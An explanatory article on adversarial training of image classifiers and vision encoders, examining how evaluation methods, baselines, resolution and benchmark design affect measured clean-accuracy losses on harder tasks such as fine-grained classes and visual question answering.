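# Do adversarially trained vision models lose more accuracy on harder tasks?

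## What is adversarial training, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Adversarial training is a method for making image-recognition models resistant to deliberate tampering. Someone who knows the internal workings of even a very accurate neural network can alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network label it wrongly, often with high confidence. Adversarial training includes such altered photographs, with their correct labels, in the network's training. Many other defences have failed once researchers attacked them properly, and Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, still count adversarial training among the most effective methods. However, the resulting network usually labels unaltered photographs less accurately than a network trained without altered ones. The loss in accuracy depends on the size of the alterations,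 on the network and its training data, and perhaps on how hard the task is.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. A classifier g gives each class k a score g_k and answers with the highest-scoring class. Suppose it correctly puts an image x in class c. Another valid image z is then an adversarial example if

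$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon,$$

where d is a distance between images and ε is the perturbation radius. The set of images within the radius is the threat model. It fixes exactly what the attacker may do, and a claim that a model is robust means little without it.

Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most 4. A change that small is hardly visible at any one spot, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph at once, choosing whether to raise or lower each one.

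Studies in this area often use three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and researchers usually attack it at a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (76.5/255). A radius this large is tolerable because the digits are nearly pure black and white. CIFAR-10 contains thumbnail photographs in ten classes, and the usual radius is 8/255. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual radius is 4/255.

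### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

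For each image, the inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the radius that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimization then chooses the weights that keep the average of those worst losses small. If the worst loss is small for an image, no attack within the radius can succeed on it, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) Each step of the attack is

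$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \big),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2. If a colour value is 120 in the original image, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. It starts at a random point in that range, say 123. The gradient indicates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. If raising it would, the value goes to 125, while every other value in the image moves by 2 in its own direction. Two more steps up would bring it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The weights stay fixed during all seven steps. Training then computes the loss on the perturbed image, with its correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The attack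 starts afresh on the next batch because the network has changed slightly. Each batch needs eight forward and backward passes through the network, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, while ordinary training needs one.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so this update may not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that it does for smooth functions when the attack finds a true maximum, but deep networks meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily throughout training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this evidence, which is decent but well short of a proof, they conjectured that other gradient-based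 attacks would not do much better than PGD.

In the same experiments, networks that were too small predicted one fixed class for every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may separate two groups of points on a plane, but if each point grows into a square (all the images within its radius), the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a more complicated boundary will separate the groups. A robust classifier therefore needs more capacity than an ordinary one.

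### Measuring robustness without flattering it

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated radius. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because an attack tries only some of the permitted images and can miss an adversarial example. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a higher figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against an attack with a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

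More steps do not always help, as Croce and Hein showed. PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on the choice. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is a further weakness. Write z_i for the network's raw score for class i and p_i for the probability it derives from those scores. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, all the terms here are close to zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it doesn't change the model's answers. Croce and Hein found the problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant restored the gradients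 and gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and a rival class by another gap between scores. Rescaling the scores cancels out, so the trick with the constant no longer works. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
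- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It queries the model up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

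*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard test. This is largely because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public ranking, *RobustBench*, around it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% in that ranking, below all three figures above.

A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a group of ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. For eleven of them, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 2.3 to 6.0 points. One of these, a WideResNet-50-2, had higher robust accuracy than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The 0.7-point gap under AutoAttack could be chance on 1,000 images, but RobustBench's own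 evaluation puts the two models in the same order. The transformer was also about five points more accurate on clean images, so anyone who trusted the PGD figures would have picked the model with lower clean and robust accuracy.

AutoAttack has also overestimated robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, one defence scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the evaluators add adversarial examples made by attacking a related model. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

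This matters for clean accuracy because a defence that does not work can lose very little of it. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a 2020 method near the bottom of the same leaderboard, has a clean accuracy of 93.79%, about a percentage point below an ordinary network, and a robust accuracy of 0.26%.

### How much accuracy models lose

The clean-accuracy loss is how far a robust model's clean accuracy falls below that of a comparable model trained without attacks. It was already visible in the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made it their subject, while crediting several earlier papers with the observation. They trained the same network at several radii:

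| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 (25.5/255) | 99.31% | 99.36% | −0.05 | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.2 (51/255) | 99.31% | 98.99% | 0.32 | 92.86% |
| MNIST | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 99.31% | 97.37% | 1.94 | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 2.56 | 69.92% |
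| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 5.66 | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.63 | 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy slightly more than doubles each time the radius doubles. The gain in robustness is considerable, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps less than 1% accuracy under attack at even the smallest of these radii. Mixing clean images into the training batches recovers part of the loss (84.72% clean accuracy instead of 79.57% at 8/255) but lowers robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

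The early evidence for ImageNet is more limited. Adversarial training on the full dataset took too much computation, so Tsipras and colleagues merged similar classes into a few broad animal groups, such as "dog" and "bird", and used a default radius of 0.005, about 1.3/255. Clean accuracy again fell as the radius grew. But telling dogs from birds is far easier than the 1,000-class problem, so the result is only weak evidence about fine distinctions.

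However, they found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST, much as any other way of varying the images would. The gain shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. They also proved that high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy can be incompatible, using a simple artificial dataset.

The figures have improved a great deal since. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the same list, but this understates the loss, because the robust model is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A robust model with the same architecture as the ordinary one, a WideResNet-28-10, reaches 92.44%, which is 2.3 points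 lower, and it was also trained on 20 million synthetic images. The leaderboard does not report how accurate an ordinary network would be with the same extra images.

In May 2026, a large Swin transformer topped Croce and colleagues' list for ImageNet at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. The only ordinarily trained model on that list is a ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, with a clean accuracy of 76.52%. The Swin's two-point lead is an artefact of comparing different networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training improves accuracy. Among ResNet-50s alone, the best adversarially trained model has a clean accuracy of 64.02%, a loss of 12.5 points. Two others lose 14 and 21 points, and the one that loses 21 was trained with a method designed for speed. Neither list had an entry newer than 2024, so the top-ranked models may not be the best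 available.

The measured accuracy loss can depend as much on the baseline as on the defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares RobustBench models with ordinary ones and reports an average ImageNet loss of 17.88 points against the best ordinary model and 9.48 points against the median one. Loss figures are of little use unless they come with both the baseline and the perturbation radius.

### From labels to questions about pictures

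All of these figures concern a model that picks one label from a fixed list. Most of the evidence on harder tasks comes from two other systems, CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has a vision encoder that turns an image into numerical features and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that each image's features lay close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose features are closest to the picture's. This method, called zero-shot classification, lets researchers test one encoder on pets, car models and satellite images without retraining it for each.

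LLaVA (2023) is a multimodal language model, which means it receives image features from a vision encoder, in this case CLIP's. The encoder produces a set of features for each small patch of the image. A small connecting network converts these features into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model uses them and the user's question to write an answer. LLaVA's original training changed the connecting network and the language model but not the encoder. Researchers can therefore replace the encoder with an adversarially trained copy (TeCoA and FARE are the most common training methods) and ask the same questions again.

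With that swap, we can ask whether the clean-accuracy loss grows when the task is harder than naming a familiar object, such as telling apart two versions of the same car, reading a street sign, or working out which of two people in a scene is holding the umbrella. Someone who wants a robust model for general use will mostly find figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those figures are a fair guide if the loss is about the same on every task. But if it grows with difficulty, an encoder that loses a few points on ImageNet could lose many more on its users' tasks, and the leaderboard would not show this. A robust model is also not necessarily sturdier in general. Adversarial training helps on average across the various kinds of image corruption, but it can hurt on particular ones. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of images correctly under heavy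 simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%.

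## What counts as a harder task, and how can losses be compared?

Telling apart two versions of a car, reading a street sign and working out who is holding an umbrella are harder than recognising a dog, but for different reasons. An encoder that has lost fine detail might confuse the cars and misread the sign but still find the umbrella. Whether a model loses more accuracy on harder tasks may therefore depend on what makes them hard.

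### Six kinds of difficulty

Classification gets harder when there are more classes, when the classes look more alike, or when the images are unusual, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Other tasks are hard because they depend on small details, such as lettering a few pixels high, or on relations between objects, such as which cup is to the left of the tray. All of these are harder mainly for the vision encoder. LLaVA's language model cannot recover a letter or a position that is missing from the encoder's features.

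Questions that require outside knowledge add work for the language model rather than the image encoder. If someone asks which country a dish in a photograph comes from, the encoder has to identify the dish, and the language model has to supply the country. A robust encoder could do well on such a question if the dish is easy to recognise. Questions that need several steps of inference also depend on the language model, although mistakes about individual objects can add up over the steps.

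A model that scores no better than guessing has no accuracy left to lose, so low scores alone are not a good reason to call a task hard. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduces 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image, grouped by ability. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, scored 58.8% on coarse perception (such as the type of scene), but 24.0% on fine-grained perception and 22.8% on mathematics. Guessing gives about 25%, so a worse encoder could hardly lower the scores for fine detail and mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VITRIX-CLIPIN* that standard CLIP is already weak on colour, quantity and spatial relations, so tasks about relations may have a milder form of this problem.

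Low scores can also come from bad questions or from the answer format. For *DatBench*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) discarded 42% of the samples in the spatial-reasoning category, mostly because the images' resolution was too low to determine the answer. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the average accuracy of 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5% on the same diagrams when the team removed the answer options.

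### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on harder tasks comes from ten benchmarks. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests robust models on all of them except OK-VQA. Two of the ten, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, are zero-shot classification tests for CLIP, and the other eight are question sets for models such as LLaVA.

| Benchmark | Contents | Demand on the eye | Demand on the language model |
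|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled wrongly | Misleading views and settings | None |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | Unfamiliar viewpoints and backgrounds | None |
| VQAv2 | Short open questions about everyday photographs | Objects, colours, counts, actions | Mostly common sense |
| GQA | Computer-generated questions about everyday photographs | Objects, their attributes and relations | Following several steps |
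| OK-VQA | Questions about everyday photographs that need facts from elsewhere | Recognising the main objects | Outside knowledge |
| TextVQA | Questions about writing in photographs | Reading small text | Picking out the relevant words |
| VizWiz | Questions from blind people about photographs they took | Coping with blur and bad framing | Recognising unanswerable questions |
| ScienceQA with images | Multiple-choice school science questions | Diagrams, maps and pictures, often not essential | School knowledge and reasoning |
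| POPE | Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present | Detecting the object | Not assuming that a likely object is there |
| MME (perception part) | Yes-or-no questions on objects, counts, colours, posters, landmarks and more | Recognition from coarse to fine | Some names and general knowledge |

### Answering without the picture

A language model can often guess the answer from the question alone, an ability called its language prior. The answer may be general knowledge (a mosquito has four life stages) or just likely (most toilets are white). Sometimes the question contains the answer, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

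In the original VQA dataset, "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built VQAv2 to make guessing from the question alone less useful. They showed workers each question with 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that cannot see the images must answer the question wrongly for at least one of the two images. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, so the balance is imperfect. A small network that received only the questions still scored 43.0%.

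For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used software to generate questions from a map of the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph. They then sampled the questions so that no answer was too likely to be a correct guess. A network that saw only the questions still scored 42.1%, while people scored 89.3%.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Question only | With the image | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
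| VQAv2 | 24.0% (always "yes") | 43.0% | 59.1% | Small question-only network; best of three image models in 2016 |
| GQA | – | 42.1% | 54.1% | Small question-only network; strong image models in 2019 |
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 64.1% | 68.7% | LLaVA-1.5 in both cases |
| SEED-Bench (general questions, for contrast) | 24.3% | 37.5% | 65.6% | LLaVA-1.5 in both cases |

LLaVA-1.5 loses only 4.6 points on ScienceQA when it is not given the picture. *Cambrian-1* (2024), which compares models built on 23 vision encoders, also reports an average gap of less than five points on the ScienceQA questions that include images.

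*DatBench* reports that models can answer over 70% of VQAv2 questions without seeing the image. This need not contradict the 43.0% above, because the figure pools 27 models and no single model reached it. An open question counts if any one of them guesses correctly. One model may guess "red" and another "blue", so the pool can cover both images of a pair.

*Cambrian-1* reports that models without the image score nearly 40 points above random guessing on TextVQA, and attributes this to language bias. That explanation is hard to believe, because the questions are about writing in a photograph and the result is higher than the 37.0% that Wang and colleagues measured for an ordinary LLaVA with the image. A likelier explanation is that the usual LLaVA test adds words from a separate text-recognition program to the question. If so, the models without the image had much of the answer in their prompts,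 and their scores can't be used as a baseline for tests that leave those words out.

The yes-or-no benchmarks need a different calculation. *Cambrian-1* reports that models without the image do worse than random guessing on MME. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and gives extra credit when a model gets both right. A blind model that always says "yes" never earns that credit, which probably explains the low score. POPE is usually scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 66.7, and a score of 70 is only slightly better than that.

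Question-only scores are harder to find for OK-VQA and VizWiz. On VizWiz, a model can earn some credit by answering "unanswerable" whatever the image shows. For knowledge questions like OK-VQA's, the nearest evidence comes from other benchmarks with open answers. *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reports that, without the image, average success rates are about 25% on ViQuAE and 7% on InfoSeek. On the test set in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), models average about 5% from the question alone, while the best model reaches 57.1% with the image. So a question that requires outside knowledge can still be impossible to answer without the image.

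Newer models can still answer many questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions. Commercial models averaged 51.5% without the visual evidence on the Vietnamese exam questions in *VMMU* (2025), where chance is 25.9%. Better question design helps, since models lose 34 to 61 points without the image on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

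A vision language model can score about the same with and without images either because its language model guesses well or because the task is too hard for it. On one task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models scored 0.0% both with and without the images. A damaged encoder would cause no measurable loss on that task, because accuracy is already zero.

### Why a strong language prior hides damage

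Suppose a language model answers a share g of the questions correctly without the image, and the full model answers the remaining questions correctly with probability v, which depends on how well it sees. Its score is then

$$g + (1-g)\,v .$$

If adversarial training lowers v by an amount d, the score falls by only (1 − g)d. When g is 0.64, as it is for LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, a 20-point fall in v lowers the score by 7.2 points. When g is 0.2, the same fall lowers it by 16 points. A benchmark can therefore show a small loss either because the robust encoder still processes images well or because the score hardly depends on the images.

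The formula is a simplification. If the encoder mistakes a cat for a dog, the language model can give a wrong answer where it would have guessed correctly without any image. The loss is then larger than the formula predicts.

### Three measures of loss

Let S be the clean accuracy of the standard model, R that of the robust model, and B the score of a baseline that does not use the image. For classification, B is the accuracy of random guessing. For questions, it is preferably the question-only score. The loss can then take three forms:

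$$\text{absolute drop} = S - R, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{S-R}{S}, \qquad \text{adjusted drop} = \frac{S-R}{S-B}.$$

The adjusted drop measures what fraction of the benefit of seeing the image is lost. With a question-only baseline, its denominator is the score with the image minus the score without it, which *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* calls multi-modal gain.

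The choice can reverse a conclusion. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented task | S | R | B | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pet breeds | 90% | 78% | 3% | 12 points | 13% | 14% |
| Reading signs | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10 points | 25% | 33% |
| Science quiz | 70% | 62% | 60% | 8 points | 11% | 80% |

Pet breeds have the largest absolute drop, signs the largest relative drop, and the science quiz the largest adjusted drop. Absolute drops alone would make the quiz look least affected, although the model has lost most of the accuracy it gained from the pictures.

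For classification with many classes, the relative and adjusted drops are nearly equal because B is close to zero. For question answering, the adjusted drop comes closest to measuring damage to vision, but it is unreliable when S and B are close. LLaVA-1.5's S and B on ScienceQA differ by 4.6 points, so a two-point loss is an adjusted drop of 43%. With about 2,000 test questions, sampling error alone can move each score by about a point.

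The best baseline is the standard multimodal model itself, given the same questions and prompt without the image. The language model inside it can score differently. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scores 58.9% on ScienceQA by itself, compared with 64.1% for LLaVA-1.5 without the image. With Vicuna as the baseline, the same two-point loss is an adjusted drop of only 20%. On two sets of text-only questions in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), however, LLaVA without an image does worse than Vicuna. The VQAv2 and GQA baselines above come from much older networks, so adjusted drops that use them are rough.

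### What a fair comparison keeps the same

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a comparison should use two encoders that differ only in whether their training included attacks. They should have the same architecture, image resolution, training data and amount of fine-tuning. The comparison on the ImageNet leaderboard was misleading because the models had different architectures.

Differences in resolution and training data are more treacherous, because they can imitate the very pattern in question. Wang and colleagues report results for several standard CLIP encoders, none of them adversarially trained:

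| Standard encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | TextVQA, inside LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 224-pixel images | 75.5% | 70.8% | 37.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, 336-pixel images | 76.6% | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| OpenCLIP (same architecture, other data), 224-pixel images | 72.8% | 46.5% | – |

Reducing resolution from 336 to 224 pixels lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet, 6.7 on ImageNet-A and 9.1 on TextVQA. The two TextVQA figures come from separate tests, but LLaVA models with robust encoders differ by only about a point between those tests, so most of the 9.1-point drop is probably due to resolution. Comparing a robust encoder at 224 pixels with a standard one at 336 would therefore show a larger loss on harder tasks even if adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy at all. The broader set of question benchmarks in *Double Visual Defense* has this resolution mismatch.

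Training data can have an even larger effect. OpenCLIP has the same architecture as OpenAI's model and was trained on about as many captioned images, but from a different collection. It is 2.7 points behind on ImageNet and 24.3 points behind on ImageNet-A, but 11.7 points ahead on a dataset of car models.

Fine-tuning matters at two stages. For question answering, the connecting network and the language model need the same training with both encoders. *Cambrian-1* found that more data for the connecting network improved results, and that letting the encoder learn during this stage helped on nearly every type of benchmark. The second stage is the fine-tuning of the encoder itself. TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, which is far narrower than CLIP's original training data, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this makes the encoders overfit to ImageNet. To test this, one could fine-tune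 a copy of CLIP on ImageNet in the same way and for the same number of steps, but without attacks. If that copy also gets worse at cars or street signs, part of the loss comes from the narrow data rather than adversarial training.

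## Do harder classification datasets and harder classes lose more?

At the radii researchers normally use, adversarial training lowers accuracy about as much on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues' model lost 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the RobustBench list loses 12.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so these figures seem to show that difficulty has little effect on how much accuracy is lost.

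But the ImageNet attacker can change each colour value only half as much. At 4/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues lost 5.7 points, less than half the smallest ResNet-50 loss on ImageNet at that radius. Comparing the datasets at their usual radii therefore hides this difference. Harder classes may not fully explain it, because the networks and training methods also differ, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values for the attacker to change as a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image.

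### One network, three datasets

Wang and Liu varied less between datasets. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, at the same thumbnail size, but divides them into 100 classes instead of 10. Tiny-ImageNet has images from 200 ImageNet classes, usually at 64 by 64 pixels.

They trained separate networks against two kinds of attacker. The first could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The second could make any changes with an ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of up to 128/255. It could therefore change a few pixels a lot or many pixels very slightly, and it is much weaker than the first. The table shows results for the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

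| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy, ℓ2 128/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 128/255 | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.76% | 66.36% | 4.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 65.00% | 39.27% | 8.4 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 59.36% | 40.90% | 13.0 points |

These results include no ordinarily trained networks, so they do not directly show the loss in clean accuracy. As a partial substitute, the last column shows how much more clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained to resist the stronger attacker instead of the weaker one. This extra loss rises from the easiest dataset to the hardest. As a share of the clean accuracy under the weaker attacker, it is 6%, 13% and 22%. The datasets rank in the same order under the three other training methods that Wang and Liu tested,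 although under one of them the extra loss is only 1.3 points larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The Tiny-ImageNet figure probably overstates the effect. A fixed ℓ2 limit is tighter on a larger image because the attacker has to spread the same total over more pixels, so the two attackers differ more on that dataset. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 avoids this problem, but CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so some of the extra accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 may come from having fewer examples per class.

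### Recovering some of the loss

Wang and Liu mainly aimed to reduce the accuracy loss. They compared a network's class scores for each image before and after an attack. In an ordinary network, the scores moved further when the attack succeeded than when it failed, but in an adversarially trained network they moved less. Wang and Liu conclude that training has already made the network insensitive to changes in the images on which attacks succeed, and that the problem is a decision boundary too close to those images. Many researchers instead blame the loss on adversarial examples that the network has not learned well enough, and try to train harder on them.

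Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), asks the scores to change steadily on the way from the clean image x to its adversarial version x′. It takes the image halfway between the two, x̃, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}\big( 2[z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)], \; 2[z(x') - z(\tilde{x})] \big), \qquad \tilde{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + x').$$

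Here z is the network's raw scores, MSE is the mean squared difference, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the scores change equally over the two halves of the path.

Wang and Liu added RPAT to four other methods. Of these, TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack, MART puts more emphasis on images the network gets wrong, and Consistency-AT trains the network to make similar predictions on attacked versions of differently cropped or altered copies of an image. The table shows the change in points, first for clean accuracy and then for robust accuracy at 8/255.

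| RPAT added to | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | +0.28 / +1.26 | +1.66 / −0.14 | +1.36 / +0.70 |
| TRADES | +0.35 / −0.15 | +2.11 / +0.54 | +2.02 / +0.32 |
| MART | −2.49 / +0.33 | +0.89 / +0.34 | +2.06 / +0.61 |
| Consistency-AT | +0.70 / +1.26 | +1.80 / +0.92 | +3.20 / +1.24 |

Clean accuracy changes by an average of −0.3 points on CIFAR-10, +1.6 on CIFAR-100 and +2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. This pattern is consistent with the harder datasets having more accuracy to recover, but the gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, the best combination in the table is still about ten points below the 94% that an ordinary network of about this size reaches.

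### The same pictures with two tasks

Datasets differ in their images as well as their tasks. To separate the two, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit in the blended image and others to name the object, with 20 networks of each of three architectures for each task. They did the same on the original datasets.

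The study doesn't measure clean-accuracy loss, because none of the networks had adversarial training. It measures how quickly the accuracy of ordinary networks falls as an attack gets stronger. If f(ε) is accuracy at radius ε, the measure is

$$R = \frac{1}{f(0)\, \epsilon_1} \int_0^{\epsilon_1} f(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon ,$$

with ε₁ = 0.3, or 76.5/255. A network that the attack never affects scores 1, and one that fails almost at once scores close to 0. Dividing by f(0) stops a network from looking robust just because it started with a higher accuracy.

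ResNet-50s scored 0.57 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10. On the blended images, they scored 0.30 for naming the digit and 0.08 for naming the object. The other two architectures also did better on digits. So the task matters even when the images are the same. Blending also made the models more fragile on both tasks, which shows that the images matter too. This may be partly because blending halves the contrast of the digit and the object, which makes a perturbation of the same size larger by comparison.

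Kunhardt and colleagues used an attack with a single gradient step, so their scores are probably too high. The result still suggests why models might lose more accuracy on harder tasks at a fixed radius. If object recognition fails under smaller changes than digit recognition does, adversarial training has to change an object classifier more to make it robust. But the experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce clean accuracy.

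### Hard classes within one dataset

Comparing classes within a dataset avoids several of these problems, because one network learns every class at the same radius and image size. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of training images in each class. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks at 8/255 and reported each class's error rate (100% minus clean accuracy). The last column of the table gives the increase in error for a larger network, a WideResNet-28.

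| Class | Error, ordinary | Error, adversarially trained | Increase in points | Error multiplied by | Increase in points, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 | 17.2 |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.7 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
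| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The four classes hardest for the ordinary network lose 15 to 24 points of accuracy, and the other six lose 3 to 8. The hard classes also gain less robustness. Under attack, the ordinary network gets every image wrong, while the robust one gets 65.7% of cars right but only 17.3% of cats.

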